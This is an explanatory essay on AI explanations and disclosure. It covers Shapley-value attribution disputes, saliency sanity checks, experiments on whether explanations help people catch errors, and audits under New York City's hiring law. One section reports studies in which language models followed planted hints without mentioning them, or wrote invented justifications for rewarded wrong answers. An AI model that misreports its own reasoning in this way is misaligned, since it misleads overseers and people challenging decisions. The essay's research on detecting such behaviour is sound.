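Someone who thinks organisations should be honest with people about AI, whatever the effect, can accept all these results and still want labels. For them, an origin label succeeds if people notice and understand it, and several of the labels did well by that standard. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label in Gallegos and colleagues' study believed it, and participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study found "AI-generated" much more helpful than "misleading" for understanding how an image was made.

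A label can also help people decide whether to read or reply. A Reddit user might enjoy arguing with strangers but refuse to argue with a program. The experiments on persuasion and deepfakes could not measure this benefit, because all participants had to read the message or watch the video. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how labels affect what people choose to read.

Many people say they want to be told when AI was used, even though they may think less of the content or its author as a result. A large majority of Altay and Gilardi's American participants favoured labels on AI-generated content. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, about two-thirds of the news readers preferred a detailed account of how AI had contributed to an article, and most of those who preferred a one-line disclosure wanted to be able to open the details.

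## Tests of whether explanations match what the system did

A detailed explanation of what an AI system did is useful only if it is accurate, and the person who receives it can rarely check. Researchers can sometimes test whether the explanation matches what produced the result, usually by changing something it names as important and seeing whether the result changes as the explanation implies.

The invented lender refused an applicant who scored 34 and told her the main reason was her two missed payments. If a researcher sets the missed payments to zero, the score rises to 50, so the explanation passes the test. If the lender had instead cited how long she had lived at her address, changing that entry would have left the score at 34, and the explanation would have failed.

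Researchers with access to a model's internals can also test it by changing parts of them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a test on Claude, the AI company's language model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude seemed to identify Texas first and then its capital. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that Claude used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

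Explanations of image classifiers are harder to test. They are usually saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. If a classifier fails when a researcher blanks out the highlighted part, it may be because it was not trained on pictures with holes in them. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed removing the highlighted pixels from the training pictures and training a new classifier on what is left. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains that accuracy should fall sharply if the map picked out the right pixels. But a fall shows only that those pixels contained useful information, and the original classifier might have relied on something else.

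### How Shapley values divide the credit

Feature attribution, a common kind of post hoc explanation, gives each input, or feature, a number for how far it raised or lowered the result. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the difference between one person's result and the average result as the winnings.

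The calculation starts with nothing known about the person, so the only available figure is the model's average result. It then reveals her features one at a time and credits each with the change that follows. The credit can depend on the order, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average:

φᵢ = (1 ÷ n!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and the sum covers all n! orders in which the n features can be revealed. S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the model's average result when only those features are known.

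With the lender's formula, the order makes no difference. In the earlier example, the average applicant gains 45 points for income and loses 8 for missed payments, for a score of 57. The refused applicant gains 30 and loses 16, for a score of 34. Her income therefore has a Shapley value of −15 and her missed payments −8, which add up to the 23-point difference between the two scores.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values appeal to mathematicians because they are the only way of dividing the credit among features that meets three conditions. Features that always make the same difference get equal credit, a feature that never makes a difference gets none, and a feature's credit in a combination of two games is the sum of its credits in each.

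Shapley values depend on v(S), the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so researchers have to choose how to define v(S). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that they have done this in several ways, with very different results. Each definition produces its own Shapley value, so the mathematics does not single out one correct explanation.

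### A refusal by postcode

A town has two postcodes, North and South, with equal numbers of loan applicants. Everyone in South belongs to an ethnic minority, and nobody in North does. A lender's model that does not use ethnicity refuses everyone from South and approves everyone from North.

If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the average result is ½. A woman from South gets 1, which leaves ½ to divide between her postcode and her ethnicity. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the same calculation for two unnamed features. It has two accepted versions, which differ over what to do when her ethnicity is known but her postcode is not:

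- The marginal version keeps her ethnicity and draws a postcode at random from all applicants. Half of them live in South, so the average result is ½.
- The conditional version looks only at applicants who share her ethnicity. All of them live in South, so the average result is 1.

| Step | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode revealed first | Postcode: 1 − ½ = ½ | Postcode: 1 − ½ = ½ |
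| Then ethnicity | Ethnicity: 1 − 1 = 0 | Ethnicity: 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Ethnicity revealed first | Ethnicity: ½ − ½ = 0 | Ethnicity: 1 − ½ = ½ |
| Then postcode | Postcode: 1 − ½ = ½ | Postcode: 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Shapley value of postcode | (½ + ½) ÷ 2 = ½ | (½ + 0) ÷ 2 = ¼ |
| Shapley value of ethnicity | (0 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0 | (0 + ½) ÷ 2 = ¼ |

The marginal version gives postcode all the credit, and the conditional version splits it equally. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one, because it measures how the output changes when someone changes an input.

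### What the two answers mean for a claim of discrimination

Suppose the woman from South sues. The lender's expert uses the marginal version and reports that ethnicity contributed nothing, while her expert uses the conditional version and reports that it contributed half. Neither expert has made a mistake, because changing her recorded ethnicity would not have got her the loan, but anyone who knew only her ethnicity could have predicted the refusal.

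The conditional version cannot establish that the lender's model used ethnicity, because it would give the same even split whether the model used only postcode or only ethnicity. The marginal version does distinguish the two models, since it would have attributed the whole effect to ethnicity if the model had used only ethnicity. But its zero for ethnicity does not show whether the postcode rule shuts out a minority, which is how redlining (refusing to lend in minority neighbourhoods) works.

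Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on records from an online lending company, ranked each applicant's features with each version, and then changed the top-ranked features to average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more, as expected, because the marginal version measures the effect of changing inputs. It would therefore be the better guide for an applicant who wants to know what to change. They suggest the conditional version for detecting whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

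Each version has a weakness that an opposing lawyer could exploit. The conditional version gives credit to any feature correlated with one the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi tested a diabetes model that did not use seven of the ten features, yet all seven received some credit. They warn that an analyst could wrongly conclude from these credits that a model uses a forbidden feature.

Kumar and colleagues point out that the conditional answer also depends on which features the analyst lists. If everyone in South also has the same water company, adding the water company cuts ethnicity's share from a half to a third. If the analyst lists neither ethnicity nor the water company, postcode gets the whole share.

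The marginal version has to run the model on people who do not exist, such as a member of the minority who lives in North. This is no problem for the postcode rule. But a complex model's training data contained no one like this, so its output may be arbitrary, and any arbitrary output affects the explanation.

A table of results by ethnicity would give the woman better evidence than either set of numbers. It would show, without any attribution method, that the lender refused every minority applicant and approved everyone else. A court would still have to decide whether the law forbids a neutral rule with that effect and whether the lender had a good reason for using it.

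### Methods that failed basic checks or disagreed

Early saliency maps often looked convincing because they outlined the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained classifier's internal numbers with random ones, which destroyed what it had learned, and drew the maps again. They also drew maps for classifiers trained on pictures with randomly shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed these checks, and their maps barely changed when the internal numbers were random. Some maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. A method that passes can still misdescribe the model, because the checks only test whether its maps depend on the model.

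Different methods also give different explanations of the same result. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often encountered such disagreements. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing it.

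Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. On a neural network trained with the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a model that sorted news articles, although two of them agreed closely on images. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they chose between them, 86% of the answers either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing.

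Disagreement between the methods does not prove that any of them is wrong, because they may measure different things, as the two postcode calculations do. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method makes assumptions and that anyone who reports an attribution should state them. They also note that people can deliberately make post hoc explanations misleading.

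### Limits that better methods cannot remove

A correct attribution may not tell a person what to do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a broad class of methods can give identical attributions to models that behave very differently. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, the average score is 57, and one applicant gets 34. Any method whose attributions must add up to the difference between her score and the average assigns −23 to her income. Depending on the model, her score could rise or fall if she earned a little more, but the attribution would be −23 either way. To find out which would happen, someone has to change the income and run the model again, as a counterfactual explanation does.

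Retraining a model can also change which feature appears most important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their example is a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are closely related. Two equally accurate versions, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can rely mainly on different features.

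Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking can avoid this problem when features are closely correlated. When the lender retrains the model, the ranking must either change or misdescribe one of the versions, unless it leaves the two features tied. The researchers recommend averaging over at least 25 versions and reporting ties where the data cannot separate the features.

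Differences between versions of a model may matter less to a refused applicant than to an auditor. Only one version refused her, and a faithful account of it stays true if the lender trains another. An average over 25 versions would include 24 that played no part in her refusal, so it might not satisfy the EU court's demand for the procedure "actually applied". An auditor has more reason to want the average. Caraker and colleagues warn that an audit based on Shapley values can reach opposite conclusions about a stand-in for ethnicity, such as postcode, depending on the random start.

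### Whether language models give their real reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, so researchers test it in much the same way as other explanations, sometimes by altering it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake into a step, the model probably did not depend on that step.

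Other tests alter the question. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. For more troubling hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

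Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude on harder mathematics and programming problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a justification for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, the question was what raises the risk of cancer, and the model wrote a long argument for fish because a hint had marked it as correct.

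An omission like this could mislead someone who wants to challenge a decision. Suppose a language model assesses benefit claims, and one claimant's file contains a note that she is probably a fraud. If the model rejects her claim because of the note but cites her bank statements as the reason, she will spend her appeal explaining the statements and never learn about the note.

Anthropic acknowledges that its tests were contrived. The questions were easy enough that the models did not need to write out their reasoning, and harder tasks might force a model to reveal more of what it relies on. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead of planting hints. For example, a model may answer yes to two questions when yes cannot be correct for both, and argue differently for each. Models trained to reason at length were unfaithful less often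 than others, but still sometimes were.

A model's explanation can also be wrong when nobody has tried to influence it. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude had learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own method for doing it. Because the answer was right, a reader had no reason to doubt the explanation.

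Researchers could use this kind of tracing to check what models write. But in 2025 they needed a few hours to understand how a model processed a prompt of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the model's calculations.

### Results for newer models

A 2026 repeat of the hint test raised doubts about how to measure faithfulness. It found R1 far more likely to acknowledge hints than Anthropic had reported. Part of the difference may come from the grading, since researchers usually have another language model judge whether the reasoning mentions the hint and relies on it. When two models judged the same R1 answers, the older one counted significantly fewer as faithful.

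The replication covered thirty models, including newer ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All of them followed some wrong hints, although the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones. All thirty were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. *Lie to Me* describes a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

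The gap between right and wrong hints may be partly an effect of the test. When a hint is right, a model can also reach the answer by sound reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether the hint changed its answer. The results for wrong hints matter more for a person wronged by a decision, and those results improved unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, whereas the earlier GPT-5 had been fairly faithful.

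Outsiders also see less of the reasoning than they used to, because many of the newer commercial models in the test showed only a summary. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, an outsider cannot tell whether the full reasoning did.

### The case for models that need no separate explanation

Because of the weaknesses of post hoc explanations, Rudin argues that developers should stop trying to explain complex models used for high-stakes decisions and build inherently interpretable ones instead. If a person can follow the model's own calculation, they don't need a separate explanation that might misrepresent it. She thinks explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

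The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues say the same of deep neural networks. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, disputes that this justifies using complex models for high-stakes decisions. It argues that developers should aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the opaque one, and that many never try to build one.

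A formula using only age and previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which supports Rudin's argument for interpretable models. The result does not show that simple models would match complex ones on other tasks. A single pixel in a medical scan has no meaning that a doctor could weigh as a judge weighs age, and nobody has an inherently interpretable model that can do what a large language model does. Rudin's argument is therefore most persuasive for decisions based on a modest number of recorded facts, as in lending, benefits and sentencing.

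A simple model that is somewhat less accurate than a complex one may still leave fewer people with a wrong decision. In an invented example, the complex model wrongly refuses 80 of every 1,000 applicants and the simple one wrongly refuses 90. If 10% of the people wronged by the complex model get the decision corrected, 72 remain wronged. If the simple model's clearer reasons raise that share to 30%, 63 remain wronged. The result depends on whether people actually use clearer reasons to get mistakes corrected.

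An interpretable model can still be unfair. The rule that refuses every applicant from South is easy to understand, but it would shut out the whole minority. Amsterdam's Smart Check was also easy to understand, but its pilot showed bias.

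## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge decisions

Even an accurate explanation protects people only if its readers can use it to tell right decisions from wrong ones. To test this, researchers usually show one group an AI system's answers and another group the same answers with explanations, and compare the groups' accuracy. Some of the answers are wrong, so researchers can also measure overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

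A rise in overall accuracy can hide overreliance. Suppose an official reviews 100 benefit decisions from a system that gets 90 right. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the right decisions and corrects half of the wrong ones, which leaves 72 + 5 = 77 correct. With explanations, she finds the system more convincing, so she accepts 90% of the right decisions but corrects only 20% of the wrong ones, which leaves 81 + 2 = 83 correct. She is more accurate overall, but she misses eight of the system's errors instead of five.

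### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

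The clinicians assessed two patients unaided and six with AI predictions. Three of those six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap over the X-ray, showing which areas the model had relied on. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports these results:

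| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Accurate AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding heatmaps recovered only about two of those points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Even at the top of this range, clinicians with heatmaps would have been less accurate than with no AI.

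The researchers had meant the fault to be obvious, because the biased models' heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as bones whose low density indicated the patient's age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. But two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so they had less reason to see highlighted bones as a warning. A heatmap also shows only which parts of the image influenced the prediction, so a clinician who distrusts the prediction still has to work out the diagnosis. The study used an online survey, and clinicians treating real patients might take more care or have less time.

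Explanations added little in other medical studies. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant. A telehealth study, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, had a better result, but all the AI advice in it was correct, so it could not test whether explanations help people catch errors.

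### A pricing formula in plain view

A heatmap is only a rough guide to a complex model, so people might do better if they could see the model's whole calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw its formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions.

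People who saw the simple formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions on ordinary flats any more closely than others did, although they would have been more accurate if they had.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. The second and third bathrooms alone added $700,000 to its prediction. Participants who saw the formula could have worked this out, yet in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction.

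This difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one. The researchers concluded that the formula's details had probably distracted people from noticing that the flat was unusual.

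This study and the one on clinicians both tested older kinds of AI. This study's participants were also members of the public earning a small fixed fee, and a professional valuer might have examined a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom more closely.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a prediction in ordinary words, and such explanations might be easier to use than a heatmap or a formula. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from short profiles whether a student had passed a course or a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

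None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that this happened at least as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

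*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong.

| What people saw | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
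|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the AI's explanations were 24 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its answers. They followed its right answers 26.7 points more often, which accounts for about 16 points of the gain because the AI was right 60% of the time. The other 8 points came from correcting its wrong answers 20 points more often. They still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

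This evidence is promising but limited. Each group of 20 people saw 80 wrong answers in total. The group given the AI's explanations corrected 38, and the group without them corrected 22. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one may be a mistake.

The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing piece of a pattern. People who read a language model's explanations corrected 16% of its wrong answers, compared with 38% for people who saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance. A verbal description of a pattern of shapes is harder to check than an argument about a logic question, which readers can compare with the question's wording. This cannot be the whole reason, because people could also check the experts' explanations of the logic questions, and those helped less.

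Both teams used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Marusich and colleagues compared their explanations with ones from newer models and do not expect very different results, but they have not tested the newer explanations on people.

### Averages across many studies

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means that about 70% of them did better than the average person without AI, if performance follows a bell curve. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

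The improvement over people working alone was larger in studies where the AI gave explanations. This does not necessarily contradict the experiments above, because participants, like the benefits official, could have become more accurate just by following a mostly correct system more often, without getting better at catching errors. Studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways, such as in the task, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as cause and effect. AI agents did most of the work of finding the papers and extracting the data, and the researchers checked only small samples.

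Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that explanations work better if people also get feedback on whether each answer was right. They re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, most of which did not use generative AI. In studies with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In studies with both, they did 0.3 standard deviations better, though the true difference could be zero.

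Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none randomly assigned people to receive it or not. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. Feedback is also hard to get in many real decisions. For example, a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

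One theory is that people take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles in stages. They got 37% right on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation then made them more confident, but their accuracy barely changed, at 49%.

This theory does not fit every result. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never increased people's stated trust in a system, and reduced it for the most accurate system. What people say about an explanation may also not predict how they use it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses. How useful they said the explanations were did not correlate with whether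 the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

Too much information can also hinder people, as the pricing formula did. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through the calculations of models that experts usually consider interpretable. People were less accurate when the calculations had more steps. A caseworker may therefore struggle to follow a model that a statistician finds simple.

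A third theory is that people may not make the effort to check explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes research that found people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their logic closely. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people may ignore explanations they did not want and then rely on the AI blindly.

Skipping the check can be reasonable for a busy person. If a system is wrong in one case out of 20 and an official needs ten minutes to check each case, she will spend an average of 200 minutes for every error she finds. If the explanation names the exact record behind the decision and she can check it in one minute, the average falls to 20 minutes. An explanation that sounds convincing but doesn't shorten the check gives her a reason to stop checking.

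### Explanations that reduced overreliance

The results on logic questions suggest that explanations can help when readers can compare them with something they already have. Two other results are consistent with this, although they come from brief accounts of earlier experiments. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes one in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable when it was wrong. People were also more likely to question the AI if its visual and written explanations conflicted, perhaps because they could see the conflict without knowing the right answer. But if both explanations were wrong in the same direction, they could mislead people more.

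*From Text to Trust* (2025) cites a study that highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched a person's own reasoning. This reduced overreliance on the AI, possibly because people had less to read and could see where its reasons differed from theirs.

Information about the system as a whole may help where an explanation of one decision does not. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested models that discriminated through a stand-in for a protected trait, as the lender in the earlier example did with postcodes. People often became warier of such a model when they read an explanation and also learned that the model was biased and the stand-in was correlated with the trait. These results concern trust in the model, and people who are warier of it do not necessarily make better decisions.

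### Empty reasons

Unlike the official who reviews the case, a person who has been refused a loan or a benefit must decide whether to appeal and what to say. An explanation that satisfies her without informing her could persuade her not to appeal.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared real explanations with empty ones that contained no new information. They asked 189 people to work out the best age for someone to claim a US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, with real explanations, empty ones or none, and then did ten more without help. People rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying, but those who had read real ones made smaller errors in the test. Compared with people who had received no explanation, they earned larger bonuses but did not make significantly smaller errors. An organisation that surveys people about its refusal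 letters could therefore get good ratings for letters that don't help them.

Nobody in this experiment had lost anything or had a decision to challenge. Shymanski and colleagues also describe Ellen Langer's older finding that people accept empty excuses more readily for small inconveniences. Someone who has lost her benefit may well read the letter more critically.

In another study that Shymanski and colleagues summarise, empty reasons made people see less bias when a human moderator removed content, but not when an AI moderator did. Telling people that AI was involved could therefore make them less willing to accept an empty reason.

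### Whether explanations help people appeal

There is little evidence that explanations help people win appeals, correct their data or change an outcome. Experiments on counterfactual explanations have mostly measured people's opinions of them. In a loan scenario in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), counterfactuals were among the most popular kinds of explanation. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important factors, especially after a refusal, but may find them worse than the lists if the advice does not suit their needs.

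The same paper reports that people are much more likely to accept an automated decision if the advice that comes with it seems reasonable. This is good if the decision was right, but it could lead someone like the applicant whose file listed another customer's missed payments to drop a valid complaint.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the information people need to appeal a past decision from the information they need to get a better one next time. A loan applicant needs to know what the lender got wrong to appeal, and what to change to do better next time. A counterfactual may not be enough even for the second purpose. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) that counterfactuals tell people where they need to get to but not how to get there. An applicant told to earn 32 thousand more, for example, still has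 to find a better-paid job.

Some research has tested tools that help people make such a plan. *GAM Coach* (2023) had 41 online workers use one in an imaginary loan application and asked them what made a plan satisfactory. People may like a plan in an imaginary application even if they could not carry it out.

Some evidence suggests that people value the chance to appeal. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites an experiment in which people thought a group's division of something among its members was fairer if they could correct or appeal it. It also cites research in which people considered an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker heard it. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that an explanation may not give people a real voice if they cannot contest the decision, and that researchers should study explanations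 and appeals together.

A lender or benefits agency could run a more direct test by randomly varying whether its refusal letters give a general description, the main reasons, or the data used about the person. Researchers would then check a sample of files from each group for errors and record who appealed and who got a mistake corrected. They would need more than the number of appeals because a letter might increase it by confusing people who were correctly refused, or reduce it by reassuring people who were wrongly refused.

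## How disclosure rules have worked in practice

Until someone tests refusal letters in this way, the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from disclosure rules already in force. Researchers, state auditors and journalists have checked what organisations published under several of these rules. Their checks show whether the information appeared, whether it was any good, and in a few cases what happened next. They did not follow people whom a system had wronged, so they cannot show how many got a decision changed.

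### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. Every year the employer must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results across sexes and ethnic groups, and must post a summary of this bias audit online. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool.

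The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can keep using the tool unless another law prohibits it.

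For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices as a job seeker would, about five months after the law took effect. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted audits (5%) and 13 had posted notices (3%).

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so we cannot conclude that 95% of the employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and experience and education 30% each, must publish an audit. If it used the same software but gave the score 30%, and experience and education 35% each, it would not have to. Amazon said that its recruiters never used its biased tool to evaluate candidates.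 If that is true, this law would not have made Amazon publish an audit either.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the law required one. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have finished an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. Some employers may have posted the documents where nobody would look, or sent notices by email. The share of covered employers in the sample that posted an audit could therefore have been anywhere from 5% to 100%.

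An employer whose audit goes badly has a reason not to publish it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 if a violation lasts all year, but a published audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Enforcement also relies on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. A job seeker who finds no notice has little to complain about, since she doesn't know whether the employer uses a tool.

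Applicants who do find a notice can ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. If the employer offers no alternative, applicants can avoid the tool only by not applying.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

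In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Their collection had 386 ratios in 13 reports, or about 30 in each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 71% of reports (1 − 0.96³⁰) would contain at least one that did. A single low ratio in a long table is therefore weak evidence against an employer, especially if it concerns a small group.

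High ratios are not very reassuring either, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the ratios by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. The table shows the same calculation for an invented employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and does not know the sex of another 50 applicants.

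| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor leaves them out | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% | 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.90 |
| All are women, and none advanced | 45 ÷ 150 = 30% | 0.30 ÷ 0.5 = 0.60 |
| All are women, and all advanced | 95 ÷ 150 ≈ 63% | 0.63 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.27 |

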